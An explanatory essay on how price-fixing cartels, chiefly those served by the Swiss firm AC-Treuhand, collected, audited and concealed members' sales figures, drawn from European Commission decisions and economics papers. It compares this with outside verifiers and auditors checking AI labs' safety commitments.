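# Trusted intermediaries in cartels and third-party verifiers for AI labs

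## What can an intermediary do for rivals who distrust one another?

A cartel is a group of competing firms that secretly agree on prices, market shares or customers. Because the members remain rivals, each has reason to doubt that the others are keeping their word. Some cartels dealt with this by using an intermediary, an outside party that receives confidential information from rivals and passes on some result to them. The best-documented example is AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy that handled sales figures for several groups of chemical producers. The European Commission, the European Union's competition authority, later fined it. A firm like this, which helps a cartel to work without selling the cartel's product, is called a facilitator.

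AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have a similar problem. A lab may be willing to accept a costly safety measure, but only if its rivals do too, and it cannot inspect them to check. It also will not show them its own models, code or plans.

The comparison concerns only the method of verification, since cartels harm buyers and a safety commitment aims to protect the public. *Balancing the Conspiracy's Books* (Leslie, 2018) describes how price-fixers restrict output so that some customers overpay and others go without, and puts the overcharges in citric acid, lysine and vitamins at billions of dollars.

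### Why cartel members cheat, and why rivals miss it

Suppose five producers agree to charge $1,000 a tonne for a chemical that costs each of them $600 a tonne to make. Each also accepts a quota, the share or volume of sales the cartel allots to a member. One producer then secretly offers a rival's customer 100 tonnes at $950. It earns $35,000 while its existing customers keep paying the full price, and the rival loses $40,000 in profit. If all five do this, the price falls back toward cost and the cartel collapses, but each producer does better by cheating as long as the others don't.

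*A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964) is the classic statement of the problem. It assumes that firms in an oligopoly, a market with few sellers, want to collude, and explains that they often fail because policing the agreement is a problem of information. A member that can secretly break the agreement earns more than one that keeps it, so the agreement needs enforcement, which consists mostly of detection. Once rivals know about a discount, they match it, and it stops being profitable. A cartel that detects cheating slowly or incompletely has to keep its price close to the competitive level, where there is less to gain from undercutting.

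Cheating on a cartel agreement is hard to detect because the real price is usually private. *How Do Cartels Operate?* (Harrington, 2006) reviews about 20 European Commission decisions, a sample that contains only cartels that were caught. Price lists were often public in these industries, but in most of them the seller and buyer could negotiate the actual price privately, so a discount left no public trace. A cartel member can also cheat by keeping the agreed price and including free transport. Stigler noted that buyers invent offers from other sellers to see who will match them, so a rumor of cheating is weak evidence.

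Secret discounts are also harder to hide when more customers receive them. If p is the chance that some rival hears of any one discount, the chance that a rival hears of at least one out of n is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 per cent, a firm that gives 100 customers a discount has a 63 per cent chance of exposure, and with 1,000 customers exposure is all but certain. Cheats therefore do best by discounting to a few large buyers, and rivals have to infer the discounts from the business they lose.

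That inference is statistical. Carlton and Peltzman (2010), in *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly*, compare it to a dice game in which a player expects to lose 15 rounds of 50 and loses 20, which could be bad luck. A player who loses at the same rate over 1,000 rounds will conclude that the die is unfair. A seller whose customers drift away faces the same problem, and has already lost the money by the time the evidence is strong enough.

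Stigler calculated how much a cheating cartel member could gain without rousing suspicion. With ten sellers and 100 buyers, where each buyer has a 90 per cent chance of returning to its regular supplier, a cheat could add about 5 per cent to its sales at the expense of any one rival before that rival suspected it, or about 50 per cent across all nine. If the nine rivals pool their information, the limit falls to about 29 per cent. But Stigler also noted that one of the firms contributing to the pool may itself be the cheat. An outsider with no sales of its own to hide lacks that particular motive to lie.

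### Quotas without courts

Cartels can make policing easier by monitoring sales volumes instead of prices. Stigler thought that fixing market shares was probably the most efficient defense against secret discounts, provided that someone inspects output and that firms that exceed their quotas compensate those that fall short. The lysine cartel fits this. In late 1992, producers of lysine, an amino acid added to animal feed, had agreed on a price but not on how much each would sell. Harrington reports that the price rose to $0.98 a pound and then fell to $0.68 by March 1993. The producers agreed on how to divide sales late that year, and from then on the collusion was highly effective.

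A quota scheme depends on measuring each member's deviation, the gap between its reported sales and its quota. It also needs compensation, in which members over quota give up sales, customers or purchases to those under quota. Leslie points out that many deviations are innocent. The cartel's managers misjudge demand, a sales team that doesn't know about the conspiracy competes too hard, or a firm fills an order because turning the customer away would look suspicious. Compensation takes back the gain whatever the motive, so members need to know the size of the gap but don't have to decide whether anyone cheated.

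Cartel members cannot sue to enforce their agreements as lawful businesses can. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements to fix prices, limit output or share markets, and makes them "automatically void". No court will order a producer to respect its quota or pay what it owes for exceeding it, and a member that asked for such an order would be confessing to its part in the cartel. In the United States, that confession could lead to up to ten years in prison.

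The law offers an aggrieved cartel member only one remedy, which is to report the cartel and seek leniency. A member that reports the cartel or helps the investigation receives immunity from a fine or a reduced one. Any member can therefore destroy the cartel, and a dispute over figures that would be a nuisance between ordinary trading partners can end it.

### The six jobs

Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *Cartel bargaining and monitoring*, examined 41 international cartels that the European Commission had fined. They found that cartels often turned to a third party when trust was especially hard to establish and members doubted one another's data. The third parties' work can be divided into six jobs, which require different kinds of trust: trust in the intermediary's honesty (it will not falsify or slant a result), its discretion (it will not leak), and its competence (it will notice when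 something is wrong).

| Job | What it involves in a cartel | Trust it needs most |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the figures | Receiving each member's self-report, the figure a firm supplies about itself before anyone has checked it | Discretion |
| Check them | Comparing the self-report with invoices, accounts or other evidence | Competence, and honesty about what turns up |
| Compute a result | Working out the market total, each member's share and its deviation | Honesty, since members who cannot see the inputs cannot redo the sum |
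| Decide who sees it | Sending members the full table, or only a total | Discretion |
| Mediate disputes | Proposing a settlement when members contest a figure or the compensation due | Honesty, in the form of impartiality |
| Keep the records | Preserving the figures until members settle accounts | Discretion, and honesty about not altering them |

One party need not do all six. In the pre-insulated heating pipe cartel, auditors certified the Danish members' annual sales, while a retired executive coordinated the group and mediated. That executive had close personal connections to ABB, the member with the largest quota. Such ties would disqualify an auditor, but the members seem to have tolerated them in a mediator, perhaps because they could refuse a mediator's proposals. In the plasterboard industry, a consultant collected four producers' figures in confidence and sent back only the total,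 which was no more reliable than their self-reports. Each producer could use the total to calculate its own share, but not the others'.

These jobs don't always require an outsider. In the lysine cartel, an employee of Ajinomoto, one of the producers, kept the monthly spreadsheet. Using an insider is cheaper and lets fewer people into the secret, but it brings back Stigler's worry that a member of the cartel may cheat.

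Cartel members who settle up once a year need to keep their figures for the whole year, but an investigator can use those figures as evidence. Stigler noted that market-sharing leaves indelible traces in output records, and considered this its great drawback for the conspirators.

No intermediary on this list can punish anyone. If a member refuses to pay compensation, the others have to respond, typically by threatening a price war, and the outsider only supplies the information they act on. This may partly explain why the statistical evidence that outsiders help is weak. Schmal (2024), in *Polycentric governance in collusive agreements*, analyzed OECD data on 191 cartels and found that third parties such as business associations hardly increased a cartel's stability. The result is a correlation, and a trade association is very different from a hired auditor. Outsiders would also look less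 useful than they are if cartels call them in mainly when trust is already poor, as Levenstein and Suslow's account implies. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that hiring an outsider makes an agreement last.

### The same problem at AI labs

In September 2026, the leaders of rival AI labs publicly called for slower development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. Any of them could in theory have slowed down alone, but *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) noted that competition had driven much of the progress, and the labs' proposals depended on collaboration and, to some extent, on government regulation. *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Martin, 2026) suggested that the companies' competing incentives could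 make a slowdown unlikely.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies stated that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace the whole field. A lab that delays a release to finish its safety tests worries that the others have skipped theirs, much as a producer in a cartel worries that the others are selling too much.

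A lab can buy access to a rival's released product, but it cannot see whether the rival ran the tests it promised, what those tests found, or how the rival's staff use an unreleased model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, stress that harm can arise even from a model that a company never deploys externally. They also reject publishing everything as a remedy, because many details relevant to safety and security are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret.

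This explains the interest in verifiers, outside parties that check an AI lab's claims. An evaluator is a verifier that tests a model's capabilities, behavior or safeguards. An auditor checks a company's records and practices against a stated standard, often the lab's own safety framework, which is its published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. If a framework promises a test for cyberattack skills before every release, an evaluator can run such a test and report the score. An auditor has to read the records and question the staff to learn whether the lab ran its own test in time and what managers did when they saw the result. Brundage and colleagues use "auditing" for both activities, but they too warn that tests of a model in isolation can mislead about the company that runs it.

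Companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, potential acquirers and penetration testers (specialists who attack a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses), as Brundage and colleagues point out. These cases show that confidential checking is possible. Cartels differ in that the firm's own competitors received the result and no court would enforce the agreement. Labs are better placed on enforcement, since a lawful safety agreement could in principle go before a judge or a regulator, though a judge would still need evidence of a breach.

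All six jobs have a counterpart at AI labs, though competence matters much more there. Any bookkeeper with honest figures can measure a cartel member's deviation by subtracting the tonnes allowed from the tonnes sold. Safety commitments have no such unit. Two experts can examine the same model and disagree about whether its safeguards are adequate, and a vaguely worded framework may leave it unclear what would count as breaking it. Stigler described a similar difficulty for cartels, arguing that firms can collude on matters other than price, but that collusion becomes less feasible the less clear its basis is. His example of a hopelessly vague basis was an agreement on "directions of research".

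## What did AC-Treuhand do for the cartels?

Most of what outsiders know about AC-Treuhand comes from two cases that the European Commission brought against the firm and its clients. The first, on organic peroxides, ended in 2003, and the second, on heat stabilizers (additives that protect PVC plastic from heat), ended in 2009. The Commission published its 2009 decision with most quotations and many names blacked out, so readers can usually tell what the cartel members agreed to do but often not why.

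### The peroxide cartel

Organic peroxides are highly explosive compounds that makers of plastics and rubber use to start or speed up chemical reactions. In 1971 the three main producers in Europe, Akzo, Luperox and Peroxid-Chemie, drew up a written contract to preserve their market shares and coordinate price increases. No court would have enforced the contract, yet the cartel lasted 29 years. In 2003 the European Commission called this the longest-lasting cartel it had ever uncovered (*Commission fines members of organic peroxides cartel*).

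In 1999 the cartel covered more than 90 per cent of a market worth about €250 million a year in the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Akzo had around 43 per cent of European sales. Atofina, which had absorbed Luperox, had about 25 per cent, and Laporte, which had taken full control of Peroxid-Chemie in 1992, had about 20 per cent. The Spanish producer Perorsa, which had joined the cartel in 1975, had only about 3 per cent but led the market in Spain.

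The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 10 December 2003* (2003) describes separate cartel arrangements for different uses of peroxides, and for France, the United Kingdom, Spain and the rest of Europe. The members allocated customers, and an independent body closely monitored their detailed sales data. When a firm strayed from its intended share, the members used compensation or reassigned customers.

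AC-Treuhand was that independent body from the end of 1993. It also organized meetings, mediated conflicts, proposed market shares and hid incriminating evidence. It reimbursed the managers' travel expenses so that the illegal meetings would leave no trace, presumably because an expense claim for a trip to Zurich would have appeared in their employer's accounts.

AC-Treuhand helped set the quotas by proposing market shares, and it also measured sales against them. But the members still had to consent to the quotas, and the sales figures were of little use without that agreement. The cartel went through a period of friction in 1992, and it ended at the close of 1999 after the members tried and failed to agree on quotas.

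### From Fides to AC-Treuhand

The heat-stabilizer case shows the routine work in much more detail. It covered two product groups, tin stabilizers and ESBO/esters (ESBO is epoxidized soybean oil). The Commission treated these as separate cartels because they started and ended at different times and sold different products to mostly different customers.

| | Organic peroxides | Tin stabilizers | ESBO/esters |
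|---|---|---|---|
| Cartel ran | 1971–1999 | 1987–2000 | 1991–2000 |
| EEA market in 1999 | About €250 million | About €77 million | About €44 million |
| Members' combined share | Over 90 per cent | Over 90 per cent | Just over 80 per cent |
| Producers taking part in 1999 | Akzo, Atofina, Peroxid-Chemie (Laporte), Perorsa | Akcros, Baerlocher, CECA, Chemtura, Reagens | Akcros, CECA, Chemson, Chemtura, Faci |

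The European Commission's *Décision de la Commission du 11.11.2009* (2009) traces the tin cartel to informal talks in November 1986, when producers proposed a system of quotas. They put it into practice on 24 February 1987 in Zurich, at a meeting organized by the Swiss company Fides. The first members were Akzo, Baerlocher and Ciba.

Fides ran the service for almost seven years. In November 1993 the managers of one of its divisions bought the business and set it up as AC-Treuhand. The new firm provided the same services, and one employee represented first Fides and then AC-Treuhand for as long as the cartels lasted. When cartel members later described the work to the Commission, they often used the two names interchangeably. The Commission, however, held AC-Treuhand responsible only for what happened from December 1993 onward, after the buyout.

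New members had to use the same reporting definitions as existing ones. At a Fides meeting on 28 September 1988, the producer Harcros learned how the group defined a country, which products the statistics covered, and which figures it would have to report on the group's forms, and that there would be an annual audit. After intensive discussion, the members voted to let it in. Shared definitions matter because a firm that left a product line or a country out of its figures could exceed its quota while appearing to keep to it.

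The Italian producer Reagens joined the tin group in November 1992 and agreed to supply data going back to January 1991, so the others could see almost two years of its past sales before they fixed its quota. In January 1993 an employee of the intermediary told another member that Reagens had accepted the proposed quotas, and the group adopted them in February. So the intermediary carried offers between rivals as well as counting their sales.

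### The monitoring cycle

Each founding member of the tin cartel received a quota based on its sales in the previous year, so the quotas initially froze the existing shares. In 1990 the quotas, as shares of the members' combined sales in Western Europe, were 58.8 per cent for Ciba, 20 per cent for Akzo and Harcros together, and 21.2 per cent for Baerlocher and an associated firm, Comtin. The members revised the quotas when a producer joined, and when Akzo and Harcros merged their stabilizer businesses into a joint venture, Akcros, in 1993.

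Every member sent AC-Treuhand its sales in tonnes for each country, monthly for tin stabilizers and quarterly for ESBO/esters. AC-Treuhand added up these self-reports, worked out each firm's share and compared it with the firm's quota. It then told all the members how far each firm had deviated.

AC-Treuhand reported the results quickly. Inspectors later found a series of tables from late 1995 that it had sent to one member at that member's request. The table of 21 September showed how far each of the five tin producers was above or below its quota in August, along with a running total for the first eight months of the year. Similar tables followed in October, November and December. A member could therefore learn within about a month that a rival was selling too much, probably far sooner than it could have found out by losing customers.

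Face-to-face meetings followed a fixed pattern. AC-Treuhand sent out invitations, a program and an attendance form, and booked the hotels and restaurants. The group usually had dinner in Zurich and met the next morning at AC-Treuhand's offices. AC-Treuhand's staff apparently worked the dinner conversation into the papers and slides for the morning. The European Commission had evidence of more than 160 such meetings and dinners between 1987 and 2000. From September 1995, an AC-Treuhand employee chaired every meeting of the tin group. The Commission rejected the firm's claim that it had acted only as a secretariat.

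The members also used these meetings to fix prices. They set target prices for certain countries, and set lower minimum prices for cases where the target would not hold. For some customers they designated a supplier, and everyone else agreed to quote no less than a "protective price". A buyer who compared offers would then find that the designated supplier's was the best. Protective prices would also have helped with compensation, since it is easier to pass a customer to a rival when all the other sellers quote higher prices.

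The members held separate national meetings to turn quotas for the whole of Western Europe into deliveries to particular factories. The more junior managers who handled local sales often attended. A list from a meeting about Spain in early 1995 covers 48 customers, with volumes and prices for the firms that supplied them. Other notes from the same month set out how much Baerlocher should have sold to seven Spanish customers and how much it actually sold them.

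Producers also compensated each other customer by customer, as notes of 8 January 1996 show. A company that explained the notes to the Commission said one remark meant that Ciba should stop supplying a certain customer during 1996, and another meant that only one producer should supply a customer until the end of that year. A manager also intended to complain at the next day's AC-Treuhand meeting that Ciba had exceeded its quota at the expense of Akcros.

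The Commission wrote that AC-Treuhand's calculations meant it could require members to change their conduct, for example by exchanging customers. The January notes suggest a weaker role, in which the figures established who owed what and the members then argued about which customers should move.

#### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Three firms have quotas for the first half of a year, and report their sales to the intermediary.

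| Firm | Quota (tonnes) | Reported sales | Deviation | Second-half sales that would settle the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 530 | +30 | 470 |
| B | 300 | 290 | −10 | 310 |
| C | 200 | 180 | −20 | 220 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Firm A has taken 30 tonnes of business that the cartel had allotted to others, 10 from B and 20 from C. If A now gives up customers worth 30 tonnes, its sales fall back to 500 in the second half, but it keeps what it gained in the first. To cancel that gain too, A must sell 30 tonnes less than its quota in the second half, so it must give up 60 tonnes of its current business. It could hand C a customer that buys 40 tonnes, and deliver 20 tonnes less to another customer so that the customer buys them from B. If demand holds steady, all three firms end the year exactly on quota.

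The running totals in AC-Treuhand's tables made this kind of settlement possible because they showed a firm's position for the year so far as well as for the latest month.

### Pink, red and white papers

AC-Treuhand printed the minutes and figures for the meetings on paper of different colors. It also used pink and red paper for the peroxide cartel.

| Paper | What it contained | What happened to it |
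|---|---|---|
| Pink | Quotas, sales volumes and each member's deviation in tonnes | AC-Treuhand handed it out at the meeting and collected it at the end |
| Red | Minutes of the discussions about prices, market shares and particular customers | The same |
| White | Official minutes that recorded only the lawful discussions | Every member received a copy to keep |

The colors made it easy to see whether anyone was about to leave with an incriminating sheet. The white papers made the meetings look innocent, and the members sometimes padded them with subjects they had never discussed. In March 1992 the ESBO/esters group agreed on a general price increase and, at the same meeting, talked about filling out its official minutes with material on the "Töpfer law", named after Germany's environment minister.

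The European Commission says in one passage that AC-Treuhand destroyed the colored sheets at the end of each meeting, and in others that it kept them at its offices. Both could be true if AC-Treuhand destroyed the copies it had handed out and kept a set for its own files. According to a document from early 2000, the meetings took place in Switzerland because the country is outside the EU and the Commission could not carry out inspections there.

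These precautions had obvious gaps. AC-Treuhand displayed the main results on charts in the meeting room, and members could take notes from these and from the colored papers. They could also telephone for the latest deviations. AC-Treuhand sent figures by fax and post too, including the deviation tables of 1995, which contained much the same information as the pink papers that nobody was allowed to take home. The members could not keep everything in a locked room in Zurich, because a quota system only works if sales managers know their numbers between meetings. The Commission later built much of its case on the copies and notes that members had taken away.

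### How well did anyone check the figures?

AC-Treuhand could find a false figure in two ways, by noticing something odd in the reports or by checking a member's records in person. About once a year, an employee visited each firm's premises to verify the sales it had reported. Members had a reason to let the auditor in, because only data that AC-Treuhand had approved could serve as a basis for negotiations.

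The audits had some effect, at least at first. Handwritten notes from the tin cartel's first year list the initial quotas and the corrections that followed the audits later in 1987. So the members accepted an outsider's corrections to numbers that determined how much each of them could sell, though it is unclear from the notes whether the original errors were honest.

The checks also had limits. Members received new figures every month or quarter but were audited only about once a year, so for most of the year they relied on self-reports. One member told the European Commission that, as a small player in the market, it had been able to hide its growth and so avoid trouble with the others. This claim may be unreliable, because a company facing a fine has reason to play down its commitment to the cartel, and other producers in the case also claimed to have kept competing. Still, it is the most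 direct evidence in the decision that a member could get a false figure past the intermediary.

A small firm also has an arithmetical advantage when it underreports its sales. Suppose firm A in the example sold 530 tonnes but reports 500. If quotas are fixed tonnages, A seems to be on target, and B and C seem to have had a poor half-year. If quotas are percentages of the members' combined sales, as the tin quotas of 1990 were, the lie is less effective because it also lowers the reported total, to 970 tonnes. A's half of that is 485, so A still shows an excess of 15. To appear on target, it would have to report only 470 tonnes.

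In general, a firm with a quota share *s* that has exceeded its quota by *e* tonnes must hide *e*/(1 − *s*) tonnes to seem on target. Firm A, with half the market, has to hide 60 tonnes to cover an excess of 30. A firm with a tenth of the market that had exceeded its quota by 3 tonnes would need to hide only about 3.3. Its growth is also less likely to cause a noticeable drop in any other firm's sales.

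#### The end of the audits

In 1996 the members of both stabilizer cartels agreed to stop the audits. Notes from an ESBO/esters group meeting on 14 February record the agreement, and notes from July describe a new way of working without them. AC-Treuhand's fees fell as a result, though it still charged for its other services. The date is slightly uncertain for tin stabilizers, because the European Commission's decision mentions audits until 1997 in one passage and gives 1996 elsewhere.

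The Commission blacked out the words in the February notes that might explain the decision. Relations between the members were poor at the time. On 29 January Ciba had written to AC-Treuhand that it was leaving both groups immediately, although its representatives continued to attend. CECA left the tin group on 1 April and stayed away for more than a year. One company told the Commission that Ciba and Akcros had made their further cooperation conditional on ending the quota system. None of this establishes why the audits stopped. Members might have lost interest in quotas, wanted to save money, worried about leaving evidence or had something to hide.

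Several companies later argued that the cartels had ended in 1996 or 1997 and that AC-Treuhand had only handled lawful statistics since then. The European Commission rejected this, and the documents support its decision. A note of March 1997 lists each tin producer's deviation from its quota. In July 1998 the ESBO/esters group discussed deviations and adopted new quotas. Documents from September to November 1999 point to a successful 10 per cent price increase for ESBO/esters, more than three years after the group gave up its audits.

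The cartels did become looser, however. The members seem to have stopped using the red papers in the last two years. They were not using pink papers in 1998 either, although they discussed bringing them back. The Commission also acknowledged signs of competition in the later years, and when it set the fines, it counted the cartels as rigorously implemented only up to 1996. For producers whose participation fell outside that period, this lowered the percentage of sales used to calculate the fine from 20% to 19% for tin stabilizers and from 19% to 18% for ESBO/esters.

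The missing audits may not explain the looser discipline, because much else changed at the same time. CECA left the tin group and came back. Ciba sold its business in these products to Chemtura, then called Witco, in May 1998, and cooperation was weaker around the time Chemtura arrived. The cartels survived, so members were willing to keep colluding on unaudited figures, but those figures may not have been accurate.

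### How the cartels came to light

AC-Treuhand could hide documents from inspectors but could not stop a client from confessing. Akzo went to the Commission in early 2000 with decisive information about the peroxide cartel, which had collapsed a few weeks or months earlier. It received full immunity because it was the first to report. Atofina came forward too late for immunity, but the Commission halved its fine. Peroxid-Chemie and its parent company received a 25 per cent reduction for their help, and Perorsa, the last to cooperate, received 15 per cent.

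The evidence Atofina gave in seeking leniency helped to prove that the cartel had lasted for 29 years, and a longer cartel means a higher fine. The European Commission therefore took a further €94.19 million off the basic amount, so that Atofina would not pay more for cooperating than it would have paid for keeping quiet.

While Akzo was reporting one cartel that used AC-Treuhand, it was also withdrawing from two others. In February 2000, during an internal investigation, an employee of Akcros, which Akzo by then wholly owned, wrote a memorandum recommending that the company leave the stabilizer meetings and train staff in competition law. Akcros told the tin group on 21 March that it was leaving, and told the ESBO/esters group the next day. It offered to keep supplying monthly and quarterly sales statistics. The European Commission took this as a sign that the meetings had another purpose,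 since the members could have exchanged statistics without meeting. The tin cartel ended with the 21 March meeting, while the ESBO/esters group met until September.

Akzo did not win immunity a second time, because Chemtura applied first. Chemtura gave four oral statements and supporting documents. It had been in the cartels for only about two years, having joined when it acquired Ciba's business, and the man who had attended meetings for Ciba then attended for Chemtura. Arkema France (formerly Atofina), Baerlocher, Akzo and Ciba applied for leniency later.

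In February 2003 the Commission inspected producers' offices in France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom. It could not reach AC-Treuhand's files in Zurich, but in the producers' offices it found deviation tables, internal memoranda and handwritten notes from the meetings. The Commission gave these notes great weight because they were written at the time, when nobody was under investigation. AC-Treuhand's white papers also helped. When several companies challenged one note because it was dated 29 August 1999, the Commission used the official minutes, which the group had kept as camouflage, to show that the note's writer had attended a meeting on 29 September and had written down the wrong month.

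The decision took until November 2009, partly because Akzo and Akcros went to court over documents they said were confidential communications with their lawyers. That dispute lasted more than four years.

AC-Treuhand paid very little in fines. The peroxide fines of 2003 came to nearly €70 million, of which Atofina owed €43.47 million and AC-Treuhand €1,000. The European Commission said it had kept AC-Treuhand's fine low because pursuing this kind of firm was a new approach, and warned that organizers and facilitators of cartels could expect "heavy sanctions" in future. In 2009 it fined AC-Treuhand €174,000 for each of the two stabilizer cartels. The combined €348,000 was roughly 0.2 per cent of the total fines of about €173 million.

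The gap is partly due to how the Commission calculates fines. It bases a producer's fine on the producer's sales of the product. For a firm that had sold €10 million of tin stabilizers a year and spent ten years in the cartel, the fine would have started at €22 million: 20 per cent of annual sales for each of the ten years, plus 20 per cent of one year's sales as a deterrent. The Commission would then have adjusted the fine and capped it at 10 per cent of the firm's total turnover. AC-Treuhand sold no stabilizers, and the Commission set its fines by a different method. AC-Treuhand challenged both decisions in the EU's courts and lost.

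## How did cartels get honest sales figures?

A cartel can have a member collect its sales figures, pay an outsider to collect them, or pay an outsider to both collect and check them. AC-Treuhand was an exception because it did both, until its clients dropped the audits in 1996. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011) describe independent checks as atypical in *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*, and know of no purely American cartel that hired an auditor. Most cartels divided their markets using figures that members reported themselves and nobody could verify, and some of these cartels did well.

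### The lysine scorecard

Five companies led the world market for lysine in the early 1990s. Ajinomoto of Japan and Sewon of Korea wanted to give each producer its own territory, but the American company Archer Daniels Midland (ADM) preferred sales quotas and got its way. Harrington and Skrzypacz reproduce an allocation for 1992 that gave Ajinomoto 73,500 tonnes of world sales, ADM 48,000, Kyowa 37,000, Sewon 20,500 and Cheil 6,000. Harrington dates the group's agreement on volumes to late 1993, so these numbers may have been little more than a proposal.

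Each month the five firms reported their sales by phone or mail to Kanji Mimoto of Ajinomoto. Mimoto kept a spreadsheet, the "scorecard", with figures for four regions and for the world, and the members discussed it at their quarterly meetings. A firm that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from firms that had sold less than theirs. As long as the price was above the cost of production, each purchase moved profit from the buyer to the seller. The purchases also looked innocent, because rivals in this market often bought from one another anyway.

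The members tried to make these purchases unnecessary. When ADM's sales fell behind schedule, the others slowed down so that it could catch up. *Cartel Sales Dynamics when Monitoring for Compliance is More Frequent than Punishment* (Harrington and Montero, 2014) points out that cartels often collected figures more frequently than they enforced quotas. According to the paper, the lysine producers reported monthly and settled quarterly, although Mimoto's court testimony refers to the end of the year. Either way, a firm that sold too much in one month could sell less in the next and still finish on target.

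In January 1995 the group was pleased to find that the sales its members had reported almost exactly matched their allotments. But Cheil later told the European Commission that it had understated its sales in every report. An Ajinomoto memo of January 1994 shows that the company kept 3,500 tonnes from the cartel's auditors, and includes the instruction "Hide 1,000 tons in Thailand internal business."

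Cheil was facing a fine when it said this. The memo is better evidence because Ajinomoto wrote it for its own use while the cartel was running. The hidden amount was nearly 5 per cent of Ajinomoto's 1992 allocation, and Ajinomoto was the firm that tracked the other members' sales.

A scorekeeper also has the advantage of seeing the other figures before it settles on its own. In the cartel for citric acid, an ingredient of food and cleaning products, four firms sent their reports to Hoffmann-La Roche, the fifth member, which added its own figure last. Roche could have picked a number that looked plausible beside the others, though nothing in Harrington and Skrzypacz suggests that it did.

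### Adding up and checking

An outsider who only adds up the reports takes away the scorekeeper's advantage, but every member can still lie. The plasterboard producer Gyproc told the Commission that its competitors had sometimes understated their German sales to the consultancy that compiled the figures, to make themselves look smaller. This also made the honest firms look bigger. If an honest firm sells 250 tonnes in a market of 1,000 and a rival hides 50 tonnes, the published total is 950, and the honest firm calculates its share as 26.3 per cent instead of 25. It may then conclude that it has exceeded its quota.

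The producers of zinc phosphate, an anti-corrosion pigment, could partly check one another's sales figures. Each sent its monthly sales to a trade association, which returned the total. They then met and told one another their individual figures, which had to add up to that total. This would expose a firm that gave its rivals a different figure from the one it gave the association, but not a firm that gave both the same false figure.

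The citric acid cartel had independent Swiss auditors check its members' reported sales. It set quotas as market shares, based on average sales over the previous three years: 32 per cent for Haarmann & Reimer, 26.3 for ADM, 23 for Jungbunzlauer, 13.7 for Roche and 5 for Cerestar. Members reported their sales by the seventh of each month, and Roche telephoned the results back to them by firm and region. A firm that exceeded its quota one year had to buy from firms that had fallen below theirs the next year.

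Members still had to settle the debts that the accounts showed. By November 1991, Haarmann & Reimer was so far over its quota, and ADM so far under, that Haarmann & Reimer was supposed to buy 7,000 tonnes from ADM. It was reluctant, but eventually made the purchase after the Roche executive who chaired the group warned that a refusal would destroy the trust the cartel depended on. Harrington suggests that members worked hard to avoid such debts partly because they were unsure that anyone would honor them.

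Sometimes a rival audited a firm's figures. At a meeting about the French market, an employee of the paper producer AWA doubted the figures of a competitor, Sarrió, and got permission to audit them on Sarrió's premises. (Harrington lists the episode under plasterboard, but AWA belonged to the carbonless paper cartel.) This saves an auditor's fee, but it gives a competitor's staff access to the firm's records. The Commission later checked the volumes that carbonless paper producers had exchanged at one meeting against their real sales and found them accurate.

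The cartel of companies making sorbates, a family of food preservatives, compared the sales declared by its four Japanese members with Japan's published export statistics. The declared sales were too low, and the cartel's members called the missing tonnage "grey material". The Japanese producers could not obtain the equivalent German statistics, so they had to take the word of the German member, Hoechst.

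### Why report honestly when nobody can check?

Cheil and Ajinomoto had an obvious reason to hide sales, since each tonne they reported above quota could oblige them to buy from a rival. It is less obvious why anyone told the truth. Harrington and Skrzypacz built a mathematical model of a cartel like lysine to find out when honesty would pay. In every period of the model:

1. Each firm sets its price in secret. It then learns its own sales, which depend on all the firms' prices and on luck. Total demand also varies by chance, and no firm observes it.
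2. All the firms report their sales at the same moment.
3. Each firm pays a fixed amount, *z*, for every tonne it reports, and the other firms share the payment equally. Firms with high reports therefore pay more than they receive, and firms with low reports receive more than they pay.
4. A random draw decides whether the cartel survives. The lower the total of all the reports, the greater the chance that it collapses into ordinary competition.

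The payments remove the temptation to undercut. The five producers from the first section charge $1,000 a tonne for a chemical that costs them $600. Suppose they would charge $650 without a cartel, and *z* is $280. A producer that wins 100 tonnes from a rival with a secret price of $950 makes $35,000 before payments. It then pays $28,000 on the extra tonnes and loses the $7,000 it would have received as its quarter of the rival's payment on them, so the discount earns it nothing.

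But this works only if the producer reports the 100 tonnes. If it hides them, it keeps $28,000. If everyone knew how much the market had bought, the total of the reports would come out too low and expose the lie, though not the liar. Since demand varies, a low total could also mean a bad month. The cartel in the model doesn't try to tell the difference. It makes collapse more likely whenever the total is low, so a firm that hides sales endangers its own future profits. Reporting truthfully pays if

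(added chance of collapse from hiding one tonne) × (value to the firm of keeping the cartel) ≥ *z*

The cartel can make the added chance of collapse as large as it likes, but a harsher rule also destroys the cartel more often when everyone is honest, and that makes membership worth less. Harrington and Skrzypacz proved that a suitable rule exists if firms are patient enough and

μ / (m̄ − μ) > (n − 1) × [(pᴺ)⁻¹(p̂) − c] / (p̂ − pᴺ)

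| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| μ | Average total demand | 1,000 tonnes a month |
| m̄ | Highest possible total demand | 1,100 tonnes a month |
| n | Number of firms | 5 |
| c | Cost of making one tonne | $600 |
| pᴺ | Price the firms would charge without a cartel | $650 |
| p̂ | Cartel price | $1,000 |
| (pᴺ)⁻¹(p̂) | Cost per tonne at which competing firms would charge the cartel price anyway | $950 |

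The left side measures how steady demand is, and in the example it is 1,000 ÷ 100 = 10. The right side is 4 × 350 ÷ 350 = 4, so the condition holds. When the competitive price is the cost plus a constant, as it is here, the fraction on the right always equals 1 and the condition becomes μ / (m̄ − μ) > n − 1.

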